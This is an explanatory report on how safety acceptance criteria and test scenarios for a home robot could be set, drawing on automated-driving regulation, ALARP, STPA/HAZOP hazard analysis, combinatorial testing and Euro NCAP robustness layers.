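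In the second model, the driver anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to it. The driver decelerates at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and up to 6 m/s² when a crash is imminent.

Both models have a major advantage in that a laboratory can run them, but they may not resemble real drivers. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested whether they do in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, using 38 near-crashes from a large American study that had recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each one, another car had cut in sharply and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the events from video, removed the volunteer's braking and let each model drive instead.

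| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Typical timing compared with the volunteer (median) | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Without braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. The first model's driver failed to prevent three of those crashes. In all three, the other car was moving sideways quickly. The model's driver always waits for the same amount of drift and takes the same time to react, whereas a real driver responds faster to a more urgent threat.

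The second model erred in the other direction. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the volunteer did, and in one it reacted to a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues worry that such a model could make a crash that no human could have prevented look preventable, and so make the pass criterion needlessly strict, though for people in other cars that is safer than a criterion that is too lenient.

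The study is small and covers only one kind of manoeuvre. The volunteers had avoided a crash in all 38 events, so the models could at best equal their record. However, the researchers did not pick unusually good drivers. Two-thirds of the volunteers in these events were under 35, and the researchers think the group was probably closer to average or slightly worse drivers than to careful ones. A model that crashes where these volunteers didn't is too lenient to represent a careful driver. The researchers also point out that the regulation gives no source or reason for the first model's numbers, although Japan's car manufacturers' association has published some background.

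A comparable model for the home robot would be an adult carrying a laundry basket past a crawling child. If the committee copied the car model and compared reaction times, the robot's 0.3 seconds would easily beat the driver's 1.15. But an adult at home relies less on fast reactions than on knowing where the child is, hearing it coming and putting down the load in time. The adult can also tell a child from an object. A fair comparison would have to cover whole trips, including those on which nothing happens because the adult waited.

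A robot that is as safe as a parent on each trip could still make a flat more dangerous by making more trips. If the parents would have made only 5 of the robot's 20 daily trips themselves, the flat now has four times as many trips and, at equal risk per trip, four times the risk. Some products replace no human task. Nobody used to follow the child around as a companion robot does, so there is no human safety record to compare it with. All of its risk is new, and the sensible comparison is with a home that doesn't have one.

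### Overall risk targets

A regulator can limit total harm instead of using a human as the benchmark. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, require the maker to show that a vehicle is "free of unreasonable safety risks" compared with similar transport services. A footnote suggests that a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per operating hour, or one death per 10 million hours, could be acceptable for bringing such vehicles to market. The figure comes from accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars.

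*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, guidance from the European Commission's research centre (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), describes the figure as only an example. The maker defines the acceptance criteria, chooses which existing services count as comparable and may measure deaths per kilometre, injuries, collisions or the energy of impacts instead. If no truly comparable data exist, the maker needn't use any. The approval authority then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The guidance adds that the public tolerates crashes by automated vehicles less than ordinary crashes, so makers may want to aim to be safer than the existing average and raise their target over time.

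To compare a vehicle with such a target, the maker estimates the risk that remains in each scenario, weights it by how often the scenario occurs and combines the results. Ciuffo and colleagues warn against simply adding the risks up, since the remaining failures tend to happen in rare conditions. The maker also has the least data on those conditions.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment from March 2026, left the death rate as it was but divided the decision about self-parking cars between the approval authority and the maker. The authority now sets the pass and fail criteria, while the maker specifies the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers place this object in the car's path in up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the foot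 of a ramp. A maker who specifies a standing six-year-old faces an easier test than one who specifies a crawling baby, however strict the authority's criteria are.

Acceptable death rates also differ between products. If all 100,000 home robots run for two hours a day, they accumulate 73 million operating hours a year. At one death per 10 million hours, about seven people a year would die. A city might accept seven deaths a year from a bus service that carries millions of passengers, but no regulator would let a laundry robot that killed as many people stay on sale.

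Some rules set no numerical limit and instead require a new product to be no less safe than existing ones. This works for a kettle with a new kind of switch. It works less well for a home robot, because the closest existing product may be a robot vacuum cleaner, which weighs only a few kilograms and doesn't carry hot drinks. Under the UN regulation on automated driving that governments adopted in June 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), approval likewise depends on whether a risk is "unreasonable".

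### From an injury rate to a permitted miss rate

A laboratory can measure how often a robot fails to detect a child-sized dummy, but not injuries per million hours, because it can't let robots injure children. The highest acceptable rate of missed detections is the accepted injury rate per hour, divided by the number of encounters per hour and by the chance that a missed detection causes a serious injury.

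Assume that society accepts at most one serious injury per million operating hours, that the robot meets the child 0.5 times an hour, and that 1 missed detection in 100 causes a serious injury. The permitted miss rate is then

0.000001 / (0.5 × 0.01) = 0.0002 per encounter,

or 1 miss in 5,000 encounters. Demonstrating such a low rate takes a great many trials.

A miss here means that the robot fails to react in time during a whole encounter. If the camera model fails to detect the child in one image but detects it in the next, a tenth of a second later, that usually doesn't count as a miss. The calculation also allocates the entire injury allowance to missed detections. If the committee reserves half of that allowance for other hazards, such as brake failures and burns, the permitted miss rate falls to 1 in 10,000.

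All three inputs are assumptions, as are the ranges below. A tenfold change in any input changes the answer tenfold, but some inputs are more uncertain than others. Each row changes one input and keeps the others the same.

| Input | Value used | Plausible range | Permitted miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted serious injuries per operating hour | 1 in a million | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million | 0.0002 to 0.00002 |
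| Encounters per hour | 0.5 | 0.1 (child mostly at nursery) to 5 (child makes a game of stopping the robot) | 0.001 to 0.00002 |
| Chance that a miss causes serious injury | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 (slow robot with laundry) to 1 in 10 (tray of hot tea) | 0.002 to 0.00002 |

The chance of injury after a miss matters most because it has the widest range and is the hardest to measure. A maker can count encounters in trial households, with an adult ready to step in, but it cannot let a robot hit babies to count injuries. The adult pain data are of little use for scalds.

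The chance that a miss causes a serious injury is the input that a designer can change most cheaply. If a robot carries drinks only in closed cups and slows down near children, that chance might fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the permitted miss rate would rise from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500. Making the camera model ten times as reliable would probably cost far more.

At one serious injury per million hours, a robot that runs for 730 hours a year has about a 1 in 1,400 chance each year of seriously injuring the child it lives with. If all 100,000 robots lived with a one-year-old, that would be 73 serious injuries a year. The target sounds less strict in this form, and a committee that saw it this way might well choose a lower one.

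### As low as reasonably practicable

Under a fixed target, a maker whose robot achieves 1 miss in 5,000 can stop improving it. British safety law instead requires employers to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a coal mine, the Court of Appeal explained that this means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also uses rough limits on a member of the public's yearly risk of death. It treats a risk above 1 in 10,000 as generally intolerable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, and it expects risks in between to be as low as reasonably practicable.

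Suppose a second laser scanner, mounted low enough to detect a child lying on the floor, adds €50 to the cost of each home robot and prevents half of the 73 yearly injuries. Fitting it to 100,000 robots would cost €5 million and prevent about 180 serious injuries over a five-year life, at roughly €27,000 per injury prevented. Few people would call that grossly disproportionate, so the maker should fit the scanner even if the robot already meets the target.

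The weakness of this principle is that a laboratory can't test whether a product meets it. Someone has to judge what a precaution costs, how much it helps and what an avoided injury is worth, and the maker has both the best information and a reason to overstate the cost. The principle works best as an addition to a measurable pass criterion, with the maker required to explain in writing how the product meets it.

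### Who may accept a risk for a child or a visitor?

The adult who buys a home robot gets most of the benefit, while the child bears much of the risk. Family life requires parents to accept some risks on their children's behalf, such as driving them places, which is a reasonable argument for letting parents decide whether to own a robot. It is a weak argument for letting them decide how often the robot may fail to notice a child, because they can't find out how often that happens when they buy it. The parents of visiting children also haven't agreed to the risk.

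The EU's performance requirements for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, prohibit the system from giving the protection of people outside the vehicle lower priority than that of people inside, and from weighing lives by personal characteristics. By the same reasoning, a home robot shouldn't brake more gently for a child to avoid spilling its owner's tea.

If parents can't set the level, a committee or regulator has to, and it should set it for the most exposed people. Suppose only one home robot in ten is in a home with a small child. Averaging over all the robots lowers the encounter rate to 0.05 an hour, which raises the permitted miss rate tenfold to 1 in 500. The fleet still causes only one serious injury per million hours, but each child who lives with a robot faces a yearly risk of about 1 in 140.

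In practice, the maker decides much of this by estimating how often people meet the product and how badly it could hurt them. Outsiders can't easily check who decided the rest. For example, BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025) says that the list of organizations on Britain's robotics committee is available on request. A standard could leave less to the maker by stating the accepted injury rate, the assumed number of encounters and the assumed chance of injury for each type of robot. The maker would then have to demonstrate only the miss rate, or justify different values in public. Some of the published values would be wrong at first, but parents, doctors and rival makers could see them and object.

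## How is an open-ended set of circumstances turned into a list of tests?

A permitted miss rate of 1 in 5,000 encounters means little until somebody specifies which encounters count. The child may be crawling or asleep on a rug, by day or by night, and no laboratory can stage every variation. Developers of automated cars handle this problem in six steps. They first state the operating conditions, which are the places, users, weather, lighting and tasks the product is meant for. They then look for hazards, describe scenarios in words, give each parameter a range, choose specific test cases and decide where to run each one. A committee can use the same steps for a home robot, although some shortcuts that work for cars fail in a flat.

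### Stating the operating conditions

For the home robot, the statement might cover level floors inside one flat, with steps no higher than 1 cm; lighting that ranges from a dim night light to low sun; loads up to 5 kg; and adults, visitors and children of any age. All later steps depend on this statement, because testers won't try stairs if the maker has excluded them.

The maker therefore has a reason to exclude whatever the robot handles badly. *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems* (2024), from DGITM, the French transport ministry's infrastructure and transport directorate, calls this risk the "streetlight syndrome". If designers may leave out any hazard their system cannot handle, the system is safe by definition. DGITM accepts limits on fixed conditions, such as the road layout, visibility and the vehicle's top speed, but warns against artificial limits on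 what other road users do. By that reasoning, the robot's maker may exclude stairs, since the owner can see whether the flat has them, but not children lying on the floor, since nobody in the flat can guarantee that there will be none.

Comparing a general description with one particular route can also reveal features the designers left out, according to DGITM. A robot maker could do the same by visiting twenty real flats, where it might find mirrored wardrobe doors or a glass table.

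### Looking for hazards systematically

A committee that only brainstorms will mostly list familiar accidents. Two structured methods can help it find others. In HAZOP (hazard and operability study), which chemical engineers developed in the 1960s, the committee applies guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than" to each intended step of a process. In STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, the committee checks each command that a controller can give for four ways it could lead to harm.

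STPA suits the home robot because it does not start from a list of parts that can break. An analysis of the command "stop for a person" could look like this.

| How the command could lead to harm | Example in the flat |
|---|---|
| The robot doesn't give it when needed | The camera model labels a child lying flat as laundry, and the robot drives on |
| The robot gives it when stopping is dangerous | The robot stops in a dark doorway, and an adult walking behind it trips |
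| The command comes too early or too late | The robot recognizes the child one second late and needs a gap of 1.3 m instead of 52 cm |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The child lies down beside the base, below the laser beam and too close for the cameras, and the robot sets off again |

The team then asks what could cause each one. Possible causes of the missed stop include the child's posture, the lighting, and clutter on the floor, and these become test parameters. The method depends on the team's experience. A team in which nobody has lived with a one-year-old might not think of the child lying down beside the robot.

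ISO 34502, an international standard on scenario-based safety evaluation for automated driving, provides a grid to fill in, which makes gaps easy to notice. As summarized in DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), one annex combines the road layout and the car's own manoeuvre with the position and movement of nearby vehicles. Another covers blind spots and the limits of perception, and a third covers what affects control of the car, such as bends, slopes and natural phenomena. Similar headings for the flat would be the child's movements, the sofa that hides the child and a wet kitchen floor.

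The contents of the grid are harder to reuse for products in the home. According to the scope that BSI publishes, ISO 34502 applies to limited-access highways and excludes misuse and the design of controls and displays. Those omissions are defensible on a motorway, where few people are on foot and the rules are strict, but misuse is one of the main things to test in a home.

### Adding misuse and people with different abilities

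To find foreseeable misuse, the committee can apply HAZOP's guide words to the instructions in the robot's own manual.

| Instruction | Guide word | What people may do instead | Resulting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load no more than 5 kg | More | Stack 12 kg of wet laundry on the robot | Braking and stability at 12 kg, or refusal to move |
| Put cups on the tray | Other than | Let a visiting four-year-old ride on the tray | Refusal to move with a child on board |
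| Wipe the cameras every week | No | Leave a greasy film on the lenses for months | Detection of a child through smeared lenses |

The guide words produce many more departures than anyone can test, so someone has to judge which are foreseeable. A child riding on the tray is easy to foresee, since children try to ride on most things with wheels.

A test list can include differences in people's abilities as values of ordinary parameters. Suppose a scenario assumes that a person in the robot's way steps aside within one second of a warning tone. A deaf adult may not hear the tone, someone with a walking frame may need five seconds, and a one-year-old won't understand it. Adding the single value "does not move" covers all three, and it is probably the strictest value for collisions. Other differences need their own entries. A blind visitor's cane appears to the robot's sensors as a thin stick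 that sweeps from side to side, and a wheelchair user's feet may rest below the laser beam at 20 cm.

### What experts, recordings and injury records miss

DGITM's *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022) lists four sources of scenarios: the design process, accidents, risk analyses and driving. For a home robot, the corresponding sources are expert analysis, injury data and recorded use.

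Experts can propose scenarios that have never happened, but only those they think of. At a DGITM seminar in September 2024, officials and technical specialists listed scenarios in seven families: driving-test manoeuvres, common accidents, conflicts at junctions, vulnerable people away from junctions, secondary collisions, situations that call for caution, and courtesy. Their lists include a child running after a ball and a car slowing down to avoid splashing pedestrians. DGITM reports that the seminar produced scenarios missing from existing lists, which several countries had been compiling for years. The new lists are therefore probably incomplete too.

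Recordings show what people do and how often, but they contain few rare events. Suppose in a typical home with a small child, the child lies under a blanket in the robot's path once every five years. Recording 100 such homes for a month gives about eight home-years of data and one or two of these events, if any. Across 100,000 such homes, it would happen 20,000 times a year.

Injury records can narrow the circumstances to those that hurt people. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), from Google DeepMind, drew on 338,265 cases from 2023 in a US system that collects reports from about 100 hospital emergency departments. A language model turned reports into scenarios told from the viewpoint of the injured person or a bystander, such as a parent. The researchers also had scenarios rewritten repeatedly to make the right answer less obvious. A successor, *Can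 AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), added scenarios based on constraints on safe operation. Both papers test whether an AI model understands a danger, not whether a robot stops in time, but a committee could use the same injury records to write physical tests.

Hospital records leave out near misses and injuries that families treat at home. They also contain no accidents involving a robot that is not yet on sale. The nearest substitutes are records of scalds from cups and falls over objects on the floor.

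### From a sentence to a test case

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail, which DGITM and international regulators call functional, logical and concrete.

| Level | Home robot |
|---|---|
| Functional: words | A child crawls out from behind furniture into the robot's path |
| Logical: ranges | Child's speed 0.1 to 0.6 m/s; gap when the child appears 0.2 to 3 m; load 0 to 5 kg; light from a night light to low sun |
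| Concrete: single values | Child-sized dummy moving at 0.3 m/s; gap 0.4 m; load 5 kg; night light |

A concrete scenario becomes a test case once it has a set-up, a measurement and a pass criterion, in this case that the robot doesn't touch the dummy. ISO 34505 is devoted to this stage. BSI published it in June 2025 as *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, subtitled "Scenario evaluation and test case generation". Ranges can come from measurements of real children or from a published protocol, such as those of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme.

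The values determine what a test measures. With a gap of 40 cm, the robot fails at top speed, because it needs about 52 cm with its usual delay of 0.3 s before braking. If it slows to 0.2 m/s before it passes the sofa, it needs only 23 cm: 8 cm to stop, plus the 15 cm that the child crawls in the meantime. The robot can therefore pass by being cautious, without reacting any faster. DGITM describes similar scenes for cars, such as a bus arriving at a stop as a school lets out, with restless children on the pavement. The car should slow down even though nobody has stepped into the road.

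Combining descriptions quickly produces very long lists. For a left turn at a junction, DGITM combines four junction shapes, three priority rules, four kinds of roadside, two road surfaces, two slopes, fifteen arrangements of other traffic and two levels of visibility. This gives at least 5,760 scenarios, before adding any dangerous events. By contrast, the EU regulation on fully automated vehicles sets a minimum of about ten essential scenarios and requires a method for generating more.

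DGITM divides the work between the regulator and the maker. The regulator lists broad families of common scenarios. The maker explains which families fall outside the product's operating conditions and identifies the most severe cases within the rest. If the maker has ignored a listed family that the product will encounter, the regulator has reason to suspect that the design work was incomplete. Passing every scenario on the list does not prove safety. Treating it as proof would make the regulator responsible for choosing the right scenarios, but European law requires the maker to consider all reasonably foreseeable ones.

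The weak point is the "severity envelope", DGITM's name for the most severe cases. A product that responds safely to these is supposed to respond safely to all milder ones. This assumption holds for the kettle on a slope, and mostly for braking distances. It is unreliable for a learned camera model, because the model's worst conditions are hard to identify and it may also fail in milder ones. Testers therefore also need tests inside the envelope, and DGITM mentions choosing them at random.

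### Nine tests instead of 81

Suppose the committee decides that four factors matter most when the robot meets the child, and gives each factor three values.

- Light: night light, ceiling lamp, low sun
- Floor: pale wood, plain carpet, patterned rug
- Child's posture: crawling, sitting, lying flat
- Clutter: none, toys, laundry

Four factors with three values each give 81 combinations. If a laboratory needs an hour to arrange the room for each, the full set takes about two working weeks, before any repeats. Combinatorial testing reduces the number to nine by requiring only that every pair of values, such as low sun with a child lying flat, appears in at least one test.

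| Test | Light | Floor | Posture | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Night light | Pale wood | Crawling | None |
| 2 | Night light | Plain carpet | Sitting | Toys |
| 3 | Night light | Patterned rug | Lying flat | Laundry |
| 4 | Ceiling lamp | Pale wood | Sitting | Laundry |
| 5 | Ceiling lamp | Plain carpet | Lying flat | None |
| 6 | Ceiling lamp | Patterned rug | Crawling | Toys |
| 7 | Low sun | Pale wood | Lying flat | Toys |
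| 8 | Low sun | Plain carpet | Crawling | Laundry |
| 9 | Low sun | Patterned rug | Sitting | None |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a formula for checking such a table. With *n* factors of *v* values each, the number of combinations of *t* values is

*v*ᵗ × *n*! / (*t*! (*n* − *t*)!).

For pairs, this is 9 × 6 = 54. Each test contains six pairs, so nine tests can cover all 54 only if each pair appears exactly once. The table meets this condition. For example, the three tests with low sun include each floor, each posture and each kind of clutter once, and the same is true of every other value in the table.

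For three values at a time, the formula gives 27 × 4 = 108 combinations. Each test contains four of them, and no two tests share one, so the nine tests include 36 of the 108. One of the missing 72 is a child lying flat among laundry in low sun. Test 3 has the child lying among laundry, test 7 has the child lying in low sun, and test 8 has laundry in low sun. A robot that fails only when all three conditions occur together therefore passes all nine tests. A different set of 27 tests can include all 108 combinations.

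The savings grow with the number of factors. Ten factors with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but 15 well-chosen tests can include every pair of values from different factors. Finding the smallest set is mathematically hard, so software tools look for one that is nearly as small. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* explains that the tools can also leave out impossible combinations, such as low sun in a room with no windows.

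### How many factors combine in a failure?

Testing pairs is sensible if most failures need only one or two conditions. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a NIST guide, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) report that this was true of the conventional software they and others had studied. In one NASA application, single values triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of up to two values accounted for 93%, and combinations of up to three for 98%. In the other applications, four to six values accounted for all known failures. Kuhn et al. still warn that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of faults, or more, and call it insufficient for critical software.

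NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. The evidence for it is decent but limited. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, an earlier summary of six studies, describes the data as "certainly not conclusive", and in one of the six, the researchers had planted the errors themselves. Failures that need seven conditions at once are also rare, so they are less likely to have occurred and been recorded.

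A further reason for doubt about learned systems is that their failures may depend on several small conditions combined. In conventional code, a programmer may write an instruction that runs only if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. Those two conditions are enough to trigger a fault in that instruction. A learned camera model instead adds up many small influences from the whole image, so slightly dim light, a slightly unusual posture and a slightly smeared lens could together push the score for "child ahead" below the threshold.

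Experiments on learned systems confirm that conditions interact. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. One model succeeded in 97.1% of its ordinary tasks, in 85.8% when the lighting changed and in 59.7% when the camera moved. If the two effects were independent, success with both changes would be about 53%. In separate runs of 2,000 trials on pairs of changes, the same model consistently did worse than it would have if the effects were independent. Testing one factor at a time would therefore have overstated its robustness.

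In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) got more encouraging results when they used tests with one or two disturbances to predict the effect of three or four. They used five learned classifiers, for tasks such as recognizing traffic signs and spotting objects on the road. With three disturbances, such as blur, brightness and zoom, each absent or at one of five strengths, there are 216 combinations. They ran the 91 with at most two disturbances, trained a second model on the results and used it to predict the other 125. They report an overall error of less than 7% for tests with three or four disturbances. For one classifier, the error reached about 11 percentage points when all three disturbances were strong. They caution that the method can predict wrongly if three disturbances interact in a way that no pair reveals, and they suggest running some three-way tests as a check.

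The method is good for finding the conditions in which a model is weak. It is far too coarse to show that a robot meets a permitted miss rate of 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%, because an error of 10 percentage points is 500 times that rate. Averages over a whole region can also hide a single combination of conditions in which the model does very badly.

The interaction rule holds only partly for learned systems. Tests of one and two factors reveal a lot about average performance, but they cannot rule out a rare failure that occurs only when three or four factors combine. NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, updated in June 2026, calls the testing of systems with neural networks an unsolved problem. It attributes one fatal crash to four factors: a truck's white color, its height, its angle to the car, and a bright sky. It still recommends combinatorial testing, with five to seven factors at a time, and lists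 a 2023 study by Klück and colleagues in which three-way combinations found every type of fault in simulated driving. Search-based and random tests did not find every type in every experiment.

Learned systems can also fail intermittently under conditions in which a faulty instruction in conventional software would usually fail every time. With the same light, floor, posture and clutter, a camera model might miss the child in 1 encounter out of 100 because the child's exact position varies. A robot with that model would pass a single trial 99 times out of 100. A reasonable plan for the home robot would be to run each of the 81 combinations many times in simulation, then repeat the worst ones with a real robot.

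### Where to run each test

Simulation is the cheapest method, so it can cover most of the list. Testing the 81 combinations with ten gaps and five crawling speeds takes 4,050 runs, which a computer could finish overnight. The results are useful only if the simulated cameras fail in the same conditions as the real ones. A laboratory with a real robot and a child-sized dummy is better for testing glare, reflections and smeared lenses, which are hard to simulate accurately. Trials in real homes, with an adult ready to step in, are best for testing whole trips and behaviour that develops over weeks, such as a child making a game of stopping the robot.

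A hazard can be left off the list of tests because it doesn't suit the chosen venue. In the field tests in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), safety experts set the scope, and the leading staff for each use suggested what to check within it. Everyone agreed to test whether each robot had a working emergency stop button. For a library robot and two cleaning robots, the groups discussed electrical safety but dropped it because it wasn't feasible to test during an event. That was reasonable, provided that somebody checks it in a laboratory instead. A committee can prevent such gaps by assigning every hazard to at least one venue and recording any hazard that has none.

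### What coverage is a share of

Coverage is the share of a defined set of scenarios or parameter combinations that the tests include. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid combinations of a given size that appear in a set. The same group of tests therefore has a separate coverage figure for each combination size.

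| What is counted | In the committee's list | In the nine tests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Pairs of values | 54 | 54 | 100% |
| Combinations of three values | 108 | 36 | 33% |
| Complete combinations | 81 | 9 | 11% |

A maker could correctly advertise either 100% or 11% coverage. Coverage depends only on which tests are in the set, so a robot that hit the dummy in all nine would have the same figures. Even the 100% for single values is an overstatement, because the committee had to reduce continuous quantities to a few steps, so that "low sun" in the table, for example, is one angle of the sun through one window.

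These figures cover only the factors and values on the committee's list. Suppose a parent points out that the child likes to crawl under a blanket. The committee adds the child's covering as a fifth factor, with three values (none, a blanket or a hooded towel), which raises the number of pairs from 54 to 90. The dummy was uncovered in all nine tests, so they include only 66 of the 90 pairs, and pair coverage falls from 100% to 73%. Neither the robot nor the tests have changed, so the robot was just as likely to hit a child under a blanket when coverage was 100%.

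A test report would be more informative if it listed the factors that testers kept constant as well as those they varied. The parent could then have noticed that the dummy was always uncovered. The report would still omit factors that nobody had identified.

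## How can unusual conditions be tested while keeping the test fair and repeatable?

Car testers usually keep a pedestrian dummy's clothing constant. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) dressed an adult dummy in four different outfits and sent it across the path of three small 2023 SUVs at night. They did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US body that rates cars for safety.

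The cars were a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all of which can brake automatically for pedestrians. Each approached a crossing at 40 km/h. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes under a retroreflective running jacket, or black clothes with retroreflective strips on the limbs and joints. Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source. The crossing was unlit, lit to 10 lux, or lit to the 20 lux that the US highway authority recommends.

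The cars hit the dummy in 59% of the 167 trials. The Forester hit it in 2% of its trials, the CR-V in 84% and the CX-5 in 88%. The table gives the average speed reductions from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) for the CR-V and CX-5 using low-beam headlights. A reduction of 100% means the car stopped in time.

| Car and lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
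|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed for the strips, although strips on moving limbs help human drivers recognize a person. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have seen separate pieces instead of one human shape. Other results were also hard to predict. At 20 lux, the CX-5 slowed far more for black clothes than for white ones, and the CR-V reacted better to white clothes at 10 lux than at 20. Each figure is an average of at most six runs, so some of these differences may be chance, but the result for the strips was the same for both cars at every lighting level. Road workers wear their strips on orange or yellow, which might give a different result.

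The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating for night-time pedestrian braking in IIHS's ordinary test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. Testing organizations specify their dummies closely so that different sensors will detect them as people. Kidd and Spivey point out that this "may encourage narrow design". A system tuned to the standard dummy can score as well as one that recognizes people in general. The Forester's results suggest that 2023 equipment could already support this more general recognition.

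### Exact variations

Testers can vary the dummy's clothing, the light and the background, but uncontrolled variation would make a test unfair. If one car were tested with a dummy in white on a clear evening and another with a dummy in black in drizzle, nobody could tell which car was better.

Euro NCAP has traditionally removed as much variation from its tests as it can. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) requires a dry track and no rain, and the car may not drive towards or away from direct sun. The background must be plain, and no other objects may be within 5 m of the car's path unless the test calls for them. The pedestrian dummy's speed must stay within 0.2 km/h of the target.

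Real streets are more cluttered than test tracks. *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios* (Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues) examined 140 crashes in detail, mostly from Germany and Sweden, in which a car going straight hit a pedestrian crossing its path. In 124 of them there were posts, bins, fences or similar objects near the pedestrian's path, and in 67 something had blocked the view shortly before the crash. The sample was not chosen to be representative, but such objects were common enough in it to support the paper's description of rating tests as "greatly simplified and idealized". Leaving these objects out was part of what made the tests repeatable.

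Test conditions can vary and still be repeatable if each variation is specified exactly. The crash photographs showed posts of roughly three thicknesses: 23 cm for street lights, 12 cm for traffic lights and 7 cm for signs. All three now appear in Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), a catalogue of layouts for test laboratories. In one layout, the middle of a street-light post stands 2.5 m from the car's centreline and 1.0 to 1.5 m from the pedestrian's path. Any laboratory that knows these settings can rebuild the scene, and the maker does not need to know beforehand which scene the laboratory will choose.

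### Standard range, extended range and robustness layers

This catalogue is part of a larger revision that took effect in January 2026. Euro NCAP (2025) called the revision its largest since its overall rating began in 2009, and plans further updates every three years. A car with a poor rating can still be sold, but its maker can lose customers.

Each scenario now has a grid of test cases. The standard range holds the basic cases, and the extended range adds harder ones, such as higher speeds or a collision in which only the corners of the cars would touch. Robustness layers are controlled changes to a standard case, such as a pedestrian who walks slightly faster or a parked car beside the crossing. For frontal collisions, the standard range is worth 48 of the 60 points, and the extended range and the robustness layers are worth 6 each. Palao, Schram and colleagues describe this 80/10/10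 split as a general principle in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*.

As the grids have grown, the scenario in which the car ahead brakes has gone from four cases to 77. The original four combined two following distances with two rates of braking, all at one combination of speeds and one impact position. The current 77 combine 11 speeds, from 30 to 130 km/h, with seven impact positions. In all 77, the test car follows one second behind and the car ahead brakes at 4 m/s². Layers can then change the following time by half a second or the braking by 2 m/s².

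Laboratories run only a sample of the 77 cases. Before testing starts, the carmaker predicts a result for every case, using a colour scale that runs from green (no collision) to red (no points). It can support the predictions with simulations or simply declare them. Euro NCAP then randomly picks three to five standard cases and two extended ones per scenario, excluding any predicted red. Results vary a little between laboratories, so a prediction counts as correct if the impact speed is within 2 km/h of the predicted band.

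Under this scoring, makers score lower on average if they bluff than if they predict honestly. Suppose a car would score nothing in a tenth of its standard cases and full marks in the rest. A maker that predicts this honestly gets 90% of the points. If the maker instead predicts full marks in every case and the laboratory runs three random tests, there is a 73% chance that the tests miss all the bad cases and the maker gets full marks. There is a 24% chance that one test hits a bad case, which cuts the score to 67%. With two or more hits, the score is zero. On average the bluff earns 89%, slightly less than honesty. If half of the cases were bad, bluffing would earn about 38% instead of 50%.

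There are two kinds of layer. "Decision and control" layers change how the dummy or target vehicle moves, or how someone drives the test car. In one of these, a person takes over the steering from a robot four seconds before the expected collision and may look at a phone to avoid reacting to the dummy. "Perception" layers change what the sensors must recognize, such as clothing, weather, glare and clutter. According to *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, the main difference in how the programme evaluates them is whether it requires a physical test.

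For decision and control, the laboratory randomly picks one layer per scenario and applies it to the standard cases it has drawn. If the car does worse than predicted, the maker loses that layer for the scenario and the laboratory repeats the test without it. If the same layer fails in two scenarios with the same kind of road user, the maker loses it in all scenarios with that road user. Claims about layers the laboratory didn't pick still stand, so overclaiming is less risky here than in the main grid.

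The layers count only in scenarios where the car has earned at least half of the standard-range points, because even a car that never braked would be perfectly consistent.

If a car misses its prediction in a test without a layer, the maker can pay for two more runs, and the car must pass both. This is fair when a gust of wind has moved the dummy, but it also makes it easier for a system that fails now and then to pass. A car that brakes properly in nine runs out of ten would pass about 98% of the time.

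### What the pilot research found

Palao and colleagues report that, in the research before the new rules, most cars that did well in the basic frontal tests also coped with moderate changes in speed or impact position. These cars did worse when they had little time to react, for example when a pedestrian emerged from behind parked cars and would be hit by the near side of the car's front.

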